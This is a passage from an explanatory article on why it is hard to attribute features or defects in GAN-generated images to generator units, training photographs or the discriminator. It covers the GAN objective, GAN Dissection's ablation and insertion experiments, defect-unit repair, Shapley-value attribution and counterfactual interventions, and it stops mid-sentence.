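# Why it is hard to say which part of a generative adversarial network caused an image

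## How a GAN is trained, and three questions about what caused an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns from a collection of images to make new ones of the same kind. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from the collection and not from the generator. Training adjusts the discriminator to make its estimates more accurate, and the generator to raise the estimates its images receive. *Generative Adversarial Nets*, by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, introduced the method in 2014. Within a few years, GANs could produce images of faces, bedrooms and churches that viewers often could not tell from photographs.

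Nobody writes a rule for what a church looks like into either network, so when a generated church has a door halfway up its tower, no line of code explains the door. Anyone looking for the cause has to search millions of learned numbers, or the photographs and training run that produced them.

### From random numbers to pixels

The list of random numbers is called the latent vector, written z. Its entries have no assigned meaning. A program draws them from a simple distribution, such as the normal. The generator then runs z through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using stored weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on.

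In a convolutional generator, the common type for images, each layer outputs a stack of grids of numbers. Each grid is a channel, also called a unit. For a given z, a unit produces one activation map, a grid showing how active the unit is at each place in the picture. The last layer outputs the image itself as three grids, for red, green and blue.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied layers of 512 units and used a notation that makes the causal structure plain. Cut the generator at any layer. Call everything up to the cut h, everything after it f, and the stack of activation maps at the cut r. Then

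$$r = h(z), \qquad x = f(r) = f(h(z)) = G(z),$$

where x is the image and G the whole generator. Whatever is visible in x has to pass through r. Bau and colleagues draw the consequence that nobody need ask whether r contains the information about a door, because it must. The open matter is how r encodes it. A handful of units might stand for doors and little else, or the door might exist only as a pattern spread over hundreds of units that also take part in drawing everything else.

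### The objective and the two updates

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest between the networks as a single quantity that one network's training pushes up and the other's pushes down:

$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G), \qquad V(D,G) = \underset{\text{real images } x}{\text{average}} \log D(x) \;+\; \underset{\text{latent vectors } z}{\text{average}} \log\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr).$$

The first term depends on how the discriminator scores real images, and the second on how it scores generated ones. Both logarithms are zero or negative, so V reaches its maximum of 0 when the discriminator outputs 1 for every real image and 0 for every generated one. If the discriminator outputs ½ for everything, V = 2 log ½, or about −1.39.

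Training alternates between two steps. In the discriminator's step, the program draws a batch of real images and a batch of latent vectors, runs the generator on the latent vectors, and moves the discriminator's weights slightly in the direction that raises V. In the generator's step, it draws new latent vectors, keeps the discriminator's weights fixed, and moves the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers V. The original algorithm allows k discriminator steps for each generator step, and Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1.

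If the generator stood still and the discriminator had unlimited capacity and data, the discriminator would arrive at

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)},$$

where p_data is the distribution of real images and p_g that of generated ones. An image three times as probable in the data as in the generator's output would score 0.75. Once the two distributions coincide, every image scores ½ and the generator has nothing left to correct. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, stress that the assumptions behind this result fail in practice and that trained discriminators do not settle at ½ everywhere. The generator does not stand still either, and training can oscillate without ever settling.

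Early in training, generated images are poor, and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The discriminator's output is D = σ(s), where s is its raw score and the sigmoid function σ maps that score to a value between 0 and 1. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D, so a generated image with D = 0.01 gives the generator a signal of size 0.01, just when its images need the most improvement. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the generator's step should instead raise log D(G(z)), whose slope is 1 − D, here 0.99. The correction has the same direction but is 99 times larger. Azadi and colleagues call this "non-saturating" loss the standard one.

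### What reaches the generator, and what does not

Let θ stand for the generator's weights and ℓ for its loss on one image, in either of the two forms. The chain rule splits the gradient, the list of corrections to θ, into three factors:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial D} \cdot \left.\frac{\partial D}{\partial x}\right|_{x = G(z)} \cdot \frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial \theta}.$$

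The middle factor comes from the discriminator. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, it holds 196,608 numbers, one for each colour value. Each number is the rate at which the discriminator's output would change if that value changed slightly. The generator receives no other feedback. If a door is in the wrong place, the numbers around it can at most push those pixels towards looking more like wall, without identifying the door as misplaced.

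Real images are missing from the formula. The term log D(x), the only place where they enter V, does not contain θ, so its derivative with respect to θ is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues remark on this themselves: the generator is updated "only with gradients flowing through the discriminator". A photograph can influence a generated church only at second hand. It changes the discriminator's weights, the changed discriminator sends back a different middle factor, the generator shifts, and the next discriminator step starts from the shifted generator. (GANs that translate one picture into another are an exception, because their generators take a photograph as input.)

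After training, making an image takes one pass through the generator. The discriminator isn't used in that pass, and users normally discard it, though a few sampling methods keep it as a filter. With the weights frozen, the same latent vector z always gives the same pixels, unless the design adds other randomness. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) describes how StyleGAN, a well-known family of generators, adds random noise between its layers. An experimenter has to hold that noise fixed too. Each image then has a fixed causal chain, from the latent vector through one layer after another to the pixels.

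### Measuring the result, and where GANs are in use

Researchers usually grade a generator by its Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. They run a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through Inception, an image classifier trained beforehand, and keep the vector of internal features that it computes for each image. They then summarise each set by the mean μ and the covariance Σ of its vectors, as though the vectors followed a Gaussian distribution, and compute

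$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

with r for real and g for generated. Lower is better. FID describes sets of images, so it cannot tell anyone whether one particular church has its door in the right place. Its value also depends on the reference images and on how many images go in, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare.

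GANs have lost their lead in making pictures from scratch to diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, call these the dominant approach. GANs are still used for a range of narrower tasks. Yazdani, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Depth*, list image translation, style transfer, removing haze from photographs and producing extra training data, and De Mitri and colleagues add super-resolution and in-painting. The adversarial loss is now also used to speed up diffusion models. The original diffusion sampler took 1,000 steps per image and later ones take tens, so engineers train a fast "student" version of a diffusion model, with a discriminator that compares the student's output with real images or with the slow model's output. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned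 End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes GAN objectives as "widely used" for this, commonly with a frozen copy of a diffusion model as the body of the discriminator. *NitroFusion2* (2026) trains its discriminator with the same two logarithms as the original 2014 GAN. In *AdvDMD* (2026), the discriminator supplies a reward for reinforcement learning, and the resulting 4-step model outscores the 40-step original of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on DPG-Bench, a test of how well images match their prompts. Such work usually adds the adversarial loss to some other objective, but Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, used it alone to turn two diffusion models into one-step generators. They report FIDs of 11.03 for SDXL and 13.73 for SD3.5-M, better than the multi-step models they started from.

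### Three questions about one door

Suppose somebody has kept the latent vector that produced the image of the church with the door halfway up its tower. The question "What caused the door?" can mean at least three things.

Component attribution is the question of which internal part of the trained generator produced the door. An answer names a layer and a set of units in it. It doesn't involve the photographs or the discriminator, because the generator alone turns z into pixels. The answer depends on the layer chosen. Every layer's output is enough to produce the whole picture, so one set of units in a middle layer and a different set in a late layer can both be correct answers about the same door.

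Training-data attribution asks how the output would differ had a given training image been absent. Suppose the training set includes a photograph of a church with an outside staircase leading to a raised entrance. The direct test is to delete that photograph, retrain from scratch and compare the outputs. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this leave-one-out attribution and say its main limitation is that it requires a separate training run for each photograph. GANs add another difficulty, because the retrained generator may turn the same z into a quite different church, leaving no agreed place to check for the door.

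The usual shortcut, the influence function, estimates the effect of a deletion without retraining. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula, which includes the gradient of the model's loss on the deleted example as a factor. If we apply the formula to the generator alone, that factor is zero for every photograph in the collection, because the real-image term does not contain θ. The formula would then imply that no photograph had any influence on the church, which is absurd. Any usable version has to follow the influence through the discriminator.

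Attributing a defect to a network means deciding whether it stems from the generator or the discriminator. Perhaps the discriminator never penalised raised doors, so the generator received no correction. Or perhaps it did penalise them, and the generator still produced them. Azadi and colleagues give reasons to expect the second case, even though the generator is trained by following the discriminator's gradient. Both networks have finite capacity, telling that a distribution is slightly wrong may be easier than producing the right one, and training may have stopped too early.

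Changing the information a discriminator receives can alter the generator's internal make-up, even though the generator later runs without the discriminator. Bau and colleagues compared two generators of the same type. One was trained with a discriminator that also received a statistic on how much the images within a batch vary. The number of kinds of object, part and material that matched individual units was more than 40 per cent higher in that generator than in the other.

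Dividing the blame for a defect is harder, because each network's weights depend partly on the other's. Li and colleagues provide a clear recent example. Their discriminator reads image features through a random mixing of channels, which the program usually draws once and keeps. With a fixed mixing, image quality first improved, then oscillated and slowly declined, while the discriminator continued to separate real from generated images by a wide margin. Li and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation of the two networks around that one mixing. When they swapped in a fresh mixing at six points in training, the margin fell from about 5.0 to about 0. This alone is weak evidence, since a discriminator trained with one mixing would probably do badly with any other. A second test gives stronger evidence. New linear classifiers separated real from generated images less well through the mixing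 used in training than through a fresh one, which suggests that the generator had removed the differences visible through the old mixing and kept others. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps prevented the decline. Changing the discriminator therefore fixed the problem, but the same discriminator design had worked well early in training, so it is not obvious that the discriminator was the cause.

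Zhang and colleagues also use the terms component attribution and data attribution. They treat these two, together with attribution of an output to parts of the input, as versions of one problem that share the same techniques. Their scheme does not include attribution to a network, which arises because a GAN trains two networks against each other and keeps one.

### Why correlation is not enough

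A natural way to start on the misplaced door is to generate a thousand churches and look for units that are active wherever a door appears. This identifies candidates but doesn't show which of them caused the door. Suppose one unit draws doors and another responds to the stone arches that usually surround them. Both depend on the same earlier layers and are active in the same places, so their activation maps could look nearly identical. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit may correlate highly with an object without causing it. Moraffah and colleagues argue that, in machine learning generally, a method that considers only correlations cannot estimate the effect of altering a component.

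The other two questions have the same problem. The training photograph that looks most like the generated door may not be its source, because forty similar photographs might have produced the same door without it. If the trained discriminator gives the defective church a high score, that is weak evidence of how such images were scored by the many earlier versions of the discriminator that shaped the generator.

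What is missing in each case is a comparison with a world in which the suspected cause was different. An intervention provides one: the experimenter forces an internal value to a chosen setting and observes how the output changes. Bau and colleagues split r into the units under suspicion, r_U, and all the rest. Ablation forces the suspects to zero, and insertion forces them to a constant k, a value typical of the object in question:

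$$x_{\text{ablated}} = f(0,\, r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_{\text{inserted}} = f(k,\, r_{\text{rest}}).$$

The latent vector, the weights and the remaining units at that layer stay the same, so any difference between the altered image and the original comes from the forced units. If ablation removes the door and insertion adds one, Bau and colleagues count the set of units as a cause of doors. They measure the strength of the effect by averaging it over many images.

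The same logic applies to the other two questions, but the experiments take much longer. Deleting a photograph and retraining is an intervention, and so is retraining with an altered discriminator. Each requires a full training run, whereas an ablation takes a fraction of a second. Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights produce different generators, so a convincing answer requires several runs with the change and several without it.

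Interventions that are easy to run can also mislead. If a door survives the ablation of the units thought to produce it, other units may carry the same information, so a negative result does not rule out the ablated units. If the door disappears, the reason may be that the ablation removed the wall around it. Forcing a unit to zero while its neighbours keep their old values can also put the layer into a state that no latent vector would produce. The network will still output an image, but that image may reflect how the later layers handle strange input more than how the generator makes doors.

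## Trees, doors and windows in generated scenes

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues searched for units that correlate with objects, then tested those units by intervention. Their generators made images of churches, kitchens, bedrooms, living rooms and conference rooms. Most were Progressive GANs, which Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) described in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*. In a Progressive GAN, the generator and discriminator start at 4 by 4 pixels, and training adds layers to both as the resolution rises.

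*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up in the journal PNAS, reports that the church generator learned from 1.26 million photographs of church exteriors, without labels for doors or trees. Many of the experiments act on the generator's layer 4, which has 512 units. Each unit's activation map is an 8 by 8 grid, so each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels in a 256 by 256 image.

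### Matching units to objects

Dissection needs a segmentation network, a separate model that assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as tree or sky. Bau and colleagues used one that distinguishes 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They also split each object into top, bottom, left and right halves to find units that match only part of an object.

To test one unit against one class, the program generates many images and keeps the unit's map for each. It enlarges the map to the size of the image and marks every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold t. It then compares the marked pixels with those that the segmentation network assigns to the class. The measure of agreement is intersection over union, or IoU:

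$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\text{average number of pixels both marked for unit } u \text{ and labelled } c}{\text{average number of pixels marked for unit } u \text{, labelled } c \text{, or both}}$$

Suppose trees cover 2,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image, and the unit exceeds its threshold on 1,500 pixels, 1,000 of which lie on trees. The union is 2,000 + 1,500 − 1,000 = 2,500, so the IoU is 1,000 / 2,500 = 0.40. If we add a second image that has no trees, but where the unit exceeds its threshold on 500 pixels, the average intersection falls to 500, the average union falls to 1,500, and the IoU falls to 0.33. The IoU is therefore lowered both by activity outside the trees and by trees the unit misses.

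Bau and colleagues choose a separate threshold t for each pair of unit and class. They use the value at which the marked region carries the most information about the class, measured as the mutual information of the two regions divided by their joint entropy. They then label each unit with the class that has the highest IoU. One unit in layer 3 of the dining-room generator scores 0.34 for tables, and the tables it matches differ in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. A sofa unit in the living-room generator scores 0.29.

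Those scores are good, but the threshold for counting a unit as a match is much lower: an IoU above 0.05 and agreement on more than 75 per cent of all pixels. Two patches of equal size reach an IoU of 0.05 when they share less than a tenth of their area. A unit can even pass by chance. If a class covers a tenth of all pixels and a unit is active on a random tenth, the overlap is about 1 per cent of the image and the union 19 per cent. The IoU is then 0.053, and the two masks agree on 82 per cent of pixels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) similarly criticises *Network Dissection* (2017), the method for image classifiers that Bau and colleagues adapted, for using a threshold of 0.04 without explanation. *Network Dissection* does report that changing the threshold changes how many units count as matches but not the qualitative findings. Still, a label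 based on an IoU of 0.06 deserves little trust until someone has tested it by intervening on the unit.

### How much the labels depend on the segmentation model

Bau and colleagues compared the automatic labels with human ones for one generator of living-room images. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at the images that most activated each of the 512 units in layer 4 and described the highlighted patches in a word or two. Each unit received five to nine descriptions. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word.

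The method gave a confident label to 154 of those 201 units, and for 104 it chose the same word as the people. Most of the other 50 were near misses, such as "ottoman" for a sofa or "curtain" for a window. When a second round of workers rated the labels, they accepted 149 of the 154. The other five were rejected because people saw only the 20 images that activated a unit most, while the method used 1,000. One unit that people called "sofa" was active mostly on ceilings in the larger sample, so the method's label may well be better.

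People could name 47 units that the method could not. One of them is active on the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture, for which the segmentation network has no class. *Network Dissection* had already acknowledged that the quality of its results is limited by its set of labelled concepts. For 311 of the 512 units, no single word made up half of the human descriptions. Those units also help draw the living room, so the labelled units are a minority of the units that produce the picture. An object that the generator never draws has no matching unit.

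The choice of labelled images affects the results even for concepts that the model has learned. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) ran the classifier version of the method with two labelled collections, ADE20K and Pascal. Of 123 neurons that were strongly active with either one, 69 received very different labels. Only 7 of those 69 met the threshold for both labels, so neurons that respond to two things don't explain most of the disagreement.

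Segmentation errors could also distort the causal measurements. According to Bau and colleagues' 2020 paper, the segmentation network has a mean IoU of only 23.4 per cent on objects, and it does worse on unrealistic pictures. When Bau and colleagues dissected an older GAN that generated badly distorted bedrooms, some units were labelled "sky", "ground" and "building". They addressed this by leaving out units that are most active on unrealistic images. Ablation can also distort a picture. If zeroing some units turns a chair into a brown smear, the segmentation network may no longer detect a chair, and the chair will be counted as removed. The printed examples show clean removals, but the averages over thousands of images depend on the segmentation network alone.

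### Middle layers, and a comparison of generators

In a living-room generator with 14 internal layers, almost no units in the first layer match an object, and the two exceptions tend to match the ceiling. Units that match objects and their parts are common in layers 4 to 7, while units from layer 10 on match materials, edges and colours. In a kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues (2020) found that matches with objects and parts peaked at layer 5, where 19 units matched whole objects, 41 matched parts, six matched colours and one matched a material. In the image classifier they also tested, the last convolutional layer had the most object units.

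A church door can therefore be traced to a few units in layer 4, but perhaps not to any particular units in layer 1. This difference may come partly from the measure. Maps in the first layer have only 4 by 4 cells, so a unit there could hardly match the outline of a door even if it produced only doors.

Dissection can also compare generators with one another. In one such comparison, matched concepts rose by over 40 per cent when the discriminator received a statistic on each batch. Karras and colleagues compute this statistic, the minibatch standard deviation, inside the discriminator. They take the standard deviation of each feature at each position across the images in the batch, average the results into one number, and append that number as an extra constant map near the end of the network. A batch of near-identical bedrooms gives a low number, which the discriminator can use to reject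 the batch, and this pushes the generator towards variety. It makes sense that a more varied generator would have units for more kinds of thing.

The total number of matching units rose less, from 167 to 189. Units for whole objects fell from 74 to 55, while units for parts rose from 84 to 128, so the added concepts were largely parts of objects.

A bigger problem with crediting the statistic is that the two generators appear to differ in three ways. They appear to come from a table in which Karras and colleagues added improvements one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. Between the plain Progressive GAN and the version with the minibatch statistic, they also reduced the batch size and revised the training parameters. On bedroom images, the table's quality measure, the sliced Wasserstein distance (lower is better), was 7.60 for the plain version, 49.52 with the smaller batch, 6.54 with the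 revised parameters and 6.48 with the statistic. Nearly all the net gain in quality therefore came before the statistic was added. The same problem affects the next step, where Bau and colleagues credit pixelwise normalisation, which rescales the generator's values at each position, with 19 per cent more matching units. Karras and colleagues changed the learning rate before adding normalisation. That change lowered the distance from 6.48 to 4.02, and normalisation then lowered it to 4.01.

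Karras and colleagues also stopped these runs early to make the differences larger. Bau and colleagues found elsewhere that the number of matching units grows as training goes on, so a generator that was merely learning faster would have more of them when training stopped. The statistic may still have had an effect, but only repeated training runs with everything else equal could show whether it did.

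### Forcing units off and on

Tests within a single generator avoid that problem, because its weights stay fixed. Bau and colleagues apply ablation and insertion to a set of units U, either across the whole map or at chosen locations P. For each class, the insertion constant k holds every unit's average activation at places where the class appears, with more weight on cells that the class fills. They define the average causal effect of U on class c as

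$$\delta_{U \to c} = \underset{z,\,P}{\text{average}}\; s_c(x_{\text{inserted}}) \;-\; \underset{z,\,P}{\text{average}}\; s_c(x_{\text{ablated}}),$$

where s_c is 1 at pixels that the segmentation network assigns to class c and 0 elsewhere. To compare rare classes with common ones, they divide by the share of pixels that the class normally covers.

Suppose doors cover 2 per cent of the pixels in unaltered churches, 5 per cent after insertion and 0.5 per cent after ablation. The raw effect is 4.5 percentage points, and dividing by the original 2 per cent gives 2.25. Insertion contributes 1.5 of this and ablation 0.75. The score combines the two, so a set of units could score well by adding many doors when inserted, even if ablating it changed nothing. The removal experiments are therefore easier to interpret, because they measure only the effect of ablation.

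Objects usually depend on several units, and there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to pick 20 units out of 512. Nobody can try them all. Bau and colleagues instead give every unit a dial α between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly the intervention acts on it. At the chosen locations,

$$x'_{\text{ablated}} = f\bigl((1-\alpha)\odot r\bigr), \qquad x'_{\text{inserted}} = f\bigl(\alpha\odot k + (1-\alpha)\odot r\bigr),$$

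where ⊙ multiplies each unit by its own number. At α = 0 a unit keeps its value, and at α = 1 the intervention replaces it completely. The program then adjusts all 512 dials by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\,\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda\,\lVert\alpha\rVert_2 .$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect, and the second penalises turning up many dials. Each unit's dial starts at a value proportional to the unit's IoU with the class. After the search, the program keeps the 20 units with the highest dial values. Using 20 for every class makes classes comparable, but the optimisation does not determine that number.

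Doors are rare, so most of a church picture would give the search no useful information. Half of its trials therefore use places where the class is already present, and the rest use places where it is absent but would appear if all 512 units took their values from k.

### What disappears and what stays

In the conference-room generator, Bau and colleagues ablated 20 units for each of five classes, using the same 20 for every image, and measured the result over 1,000 random images. Most of the pixels belonging to people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

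Windows were harder to remove from other scenes. In bedrooms they were as hard to remove as chairs were in conference rooms, and in some scenes a similar-looking object, such as a painting, replaced the window. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is harder to remove when the training photographs rarely show that kind of scene without it. Chairs are nearly essential to a conference room, and building codes require windows in bedrooms.

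Windows may also remain in generated bedrooms after 20 units are turned off because some objects have more than 20 units. The living-room generator has 65 sofa units in layer 4, so turning off 20 leaves 45. In the kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues (2020) examined unit 314, which is active on parts of windows. Whether its activation passes a fixed level predicts with 78.2 per cent accuracy whether the picture contains a large window. Yet large windows often appear while the unit is inactive, and other units presumably draw those. Comparing scenes with 20 units off cannot separate this explanation from the possibility that later layers put a window into any bedroom, but larger ablations could. If spare units keep the windows in place, the windows should disappear once enough of those units are off, whereas they should remain if the later layers add them.

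Trees in generated church images keep shrinking as more units are ablated, while the buildings stay. In the 2020 paper, removing the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees cut the tree pixels by 53.3 per cent over 10,000 images. Walls and windows appeared where a tree had stood in front of a church. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator computes more of the scene than it shows, including what lies behind the tree. The experiment also allows a weaker reading. The other 492 units at that location might already have represented the wall before the ablation, but the later layers might instead have filled the gap from the masonry on either side. A plausible wall would appear in both cases, so its appearance doesn't show which explanation is right.

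According to a web page from MIT CSAIL, where much of this work took place, the work matters because it helps show whether a program draws a scene by combining objects it has learned to draw or by replaying a memorised picture. The church generator has a unit for trees (number 365), one for domes (43), one for grass (14) and one for towers (276). Trees can be removed while the church behind them remains, which is evidence that the generator combines objects. The team also used these findings to build a painting tool, in which a brush stroke switches 20 units on to draw a dome or off to erase one.

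### Doors on walls and doors in the sky

In the insertion test, Bau and colleagues forced the 20 units with the largest effect on doors to their door values at a single cell of layer 4. A door appeared if the cell was on the wall of a building, but not if it was in the sky or on a tree. The door's size, material, style and angle suited the building, although the inserted numbers were the same every time. Places that already had a window worked especially well, and an existing door sometimes grew larger. The 2020 paper repeated the test at every cell of 10,000 images, with units chosen by IoU and forced to values that each exceeds only 1 per cent of the time. Even then, putting a door in a tree or in the sky was nearly impossible.

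To find out where the door was lost, Bau and colleagues compared every later layer with and without the insertion, dividing each unit's change by that unit's usual size. The small change at layer 4 grew through the network and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, its effect was strong when the cell lay near a building and weak when it lay near trees or sky. In *On the Units of GANs*, a short account of the same research, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) conclude that later layers can "veto" a door that doesn't suit its surroundings. They say they cannot yet explain how.

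The later layers may not be the cause of the missing door, although the word "veto" implies that they are. The insertion changes 20 units at that cell and leaves the other 492 at the values they had when producing sky. The later layers combine the two sets of values, but the information that this is sky comes from layer 4. Turning off the sky units during the insertion would test how much they matter. The mixture of door and sky values may also be one that no latent vector produces, so the missing door may not reflect a learned rule about doors.

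The claim that these units cause doors holds only under certain conditions. The altered image is f(k, r_rest), so it depends on the remaining units as well as the 20 set to k. Setting the 20 units to k is enough to produce a door when the remaining units describe a wall, but not when they describe sky. This dependence can't be seen in the average causal effect, which is the same for a set of units that always makes a door on one tenth of the picture and never elsewhere as for a set that makes one at random in a tenth of all attempts anywhere. The search for door units makes the dependence even harder to see, because its insertion trials use only places where a door is possible.

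Likewise, if ablating the door units removes the door halfway up the tower, those units took part in producing it. But an explanation of why the door appeared there also has to include the units whose activations allowed later layers to generate a door at that spot.

### Units that spoil the picture

Bau and colleagues looked for units linked to visible defects, as they had for objects. In about ten minutes, a person examined the ten images that most activated each unit of layer 4 and picked out 20 units whose images shared obvious flaws. Ablating those units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Raters found the altered image more realistic than the original in 72.4 per cent of comparisons when the chosen units were ablated, and in 49.9 per cent when random units were. The random control rules out the possibility that ablating any 20 units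 would have improved the images.

These gains were measured on the generator's worst images. The FID was computed from 10,000 pictures in which the flawed units were highly active, so the improvement in ordinary output must be smaller. *On the Units of GANs* reports different numbers for what seems to be the same test. FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11, and raters preferred the repaired images 79.0 per cent of the time. The relative drop in FID is similar, at 39 per cent compared with 37 per cent in the earlier figures.

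An automatic score can partly replace the human judge. For each unit, Bau and colleagues took the 10,000 images out of 200,000 that activated it most and computed their FID against real photographs. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were also among the 20 that the person had picked. Chance alone would produce an average overlap of fewer than one unit.

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, labelled 2,000 generated images as normal or defective and trained a classifier on them. They couldn't rely on the discriminator's scores, because those for normal and defective images overlapped. They then used GradCAM to highlight the image regions behind the classifier's decisions, and ranked units by their IoU with those regions. Their best version works through the first six layers and turns down the highest-ranked 20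 per cent of units in each, in proportion to how closely they match the defects, rather than setting them to zero. The table gives FIDs for 1,000 defective images from three Progressive GANs.

| Images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective images, unaltered | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID ablated, after Bau and colleagues | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
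| Units that match the defects ablated | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Units turned down layer by layer | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The corrected church images come close to the level of normal images, but the faces barely improve. On faces, the ranking that Bau and colleagues proposed gives worse results than leaving the images uncorrected. When people relabelled the corrected images, they judged 53 per cent of the faces, 54.5 per cent of the churches and 46.8 per cent of the bedrooms to be normal.

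One flaw in the texture of church walls survived the ablation of the 20 top-ranked units, because that set left out some of the units involved. It disappeared when Tousi and colleagues instead ablated 15 hand-picked units that all shared the flaw. Ablating more units does not generally solve the problem. As the number grows, a stain in the corner fades, but the trees and the church deteriorate with it. Some corrections removed a person's glasses along with the flaw, and others turned the face or changed the shape of the building, so the ablated units evidently also contribute useful features to other images.

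Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, looked for such units without using labels. They varied the entries of the latent vector one at a time and recorded how far each could move before a given cell of a unit's map switched off. Cells in defective regions tended to be active only in a narrow range around the image's latent vector. This suggests that many defects belong to small pockets of the latent space, which training would rarely have sampled. The measure had mixed success as a guide to repair. Turning down the units identified this way raised a realism score for faces from a Progressive GAN and for all four of the newer StyleGAN2 generators. It lowered the score for bedrooms, from 1.017 to 1.002, and for churches, from 1.012 to 1.000.

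If ablating a set of units removes a flaw from an image, the flaw reached the pixels through those units. But ablating units in a finished generator cannot show why training led to units that produce the flaw.

### When several units do the same work

Redundant units also limit what single ablations can show. If either unit A or unit B is enough to draw a door, ablating only one of them leaves the door in place, so neither seems to be involved in drawing doors.

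Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, deal with this by way of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Start with all units off, switch them on one by one in random order, and record how much the output changes when unit i joins. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders:

$$\gamma_i = \underset{\text{orders}}{\text{average}} \,\bigl[\,V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\,\bigr],$$

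where S is the set of units already on and V the output. With A and B, whichever comes first adds the door and the other adds nothing. Each comes first half of the time, so each receives a value of one half. Dixit and colleagues let V be the picture itself, which makes γ a map of what the unit contributes to every pixel. Since nobody can run through every order, they sample some of them.

They applied the method to all 1,987 filters, or units, of a small face generator and grouped filters with similar maps. The early layers affected large features of the face and the late ones affected edges and texture, consistent with what dissection had found in scenes. Removing a group that contributed to teeth turned open smiles into closed-lip smiles. Removing the groups for eyes and teeth together left a dark patch in place of the eyes.

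Dixit and colleagues say the toothless faces still looked real because of adversarial training, but there is little evidence for this. The discriminator never evaluated images from a generator with parts missing. Many people in photographs also have their mouths closed, so the remaining filters may just produce a closed mouth. Dixit and colleagues are more careful about the method as a whole, which they say shows "what" each unit does and not "how".

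Besides its computing time, the method has the drawback that most of the measurements behind a Shapley value come from a generator with a large part of its units off, a state it was never in during training. This happens because units are switched on in random order, so on average half of the others are still off when a given unit is added.

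## Hybrid faces and animals

Zeroing some of a layer's units can leave the layer in a state that no latent vector produces. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) worked out when an intervention still gives an image the generator could have made without it. In their experiments, they replaced the zeros with values copied from a second generated image. The results are hybrids, such as one person's face with another person's hair, or a teddy bear in a koala's tree.

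### Faithful interventions

Besserve and colleagues treat the generator as a structural causal model, a set of equations that each compute one variable from others and still hold when someone sets one of those others to a new value. Researchers know a generator's equations exactly because the program runs them, whereas they have to guess the equations for an economy or a disease.

A counterfactual question about an image asks how it would have looked if a group of units U had held other values. To answer it, take the image x, find the latent vector z that produced it, and run the generator again with U forced to k:

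$$x = G(z) \;\longmapsto\; f\bigl(k,\; r_{\text{rest}}(z)\bigr).$$

Besserve and colleagues call this the counterfactual mapping. It requires that no two latent vectors give the same image, because otherwise the result would depend on which vector was used. The intervention is faithful if the mapping turns every image the generator can make into another image it can make. An unfaithful intervention may produce a meaningless smear or a sensible picture of something new, such as an object against a background it never appeared with in training.

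The images a generator can make include extremely unlikely ones. If the entries of its input z follow a normal distribution, an entry could be 10, though this will practically never happen. Besserve and colleagues therefore suggest limiting each entry to a range that contains most of the probability.

### Two units that share an input

Suppose a layer has two units, a and b. Unit a sets the brightness of the sky and unit b sets the brightness of the ground. Both copy the same entry of the latent vector, a number z between 0 and 1, so a = b = z. The generator can draw any scene from midnight to noon, but the sky and the ground are always equally bright.

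At z = 0.8, the layer holds (0.8, 0.8). Ablating a changes this to (0, 0.8), which gives a black sky over sunlit ground. Each value is ordinary on its own, since a is 0 whenever z = 0 and b is 0.8 whenever z = 0.8. But the two never occur together, so no latent vector gives this picture and the ablation is not faithful.

The trouble comes from the shared entry of z, which Besserve and colleagues call a common latent ancestor of the two units. If a copied one entry and b copied another, every pair of values between 0 and 1 could occur, and an experimenter could change either unit freely. Let R be the set of all states the layer can reach, R_U the set of states the group U can reach, and R_rest the same for the other units. Then U is a module if

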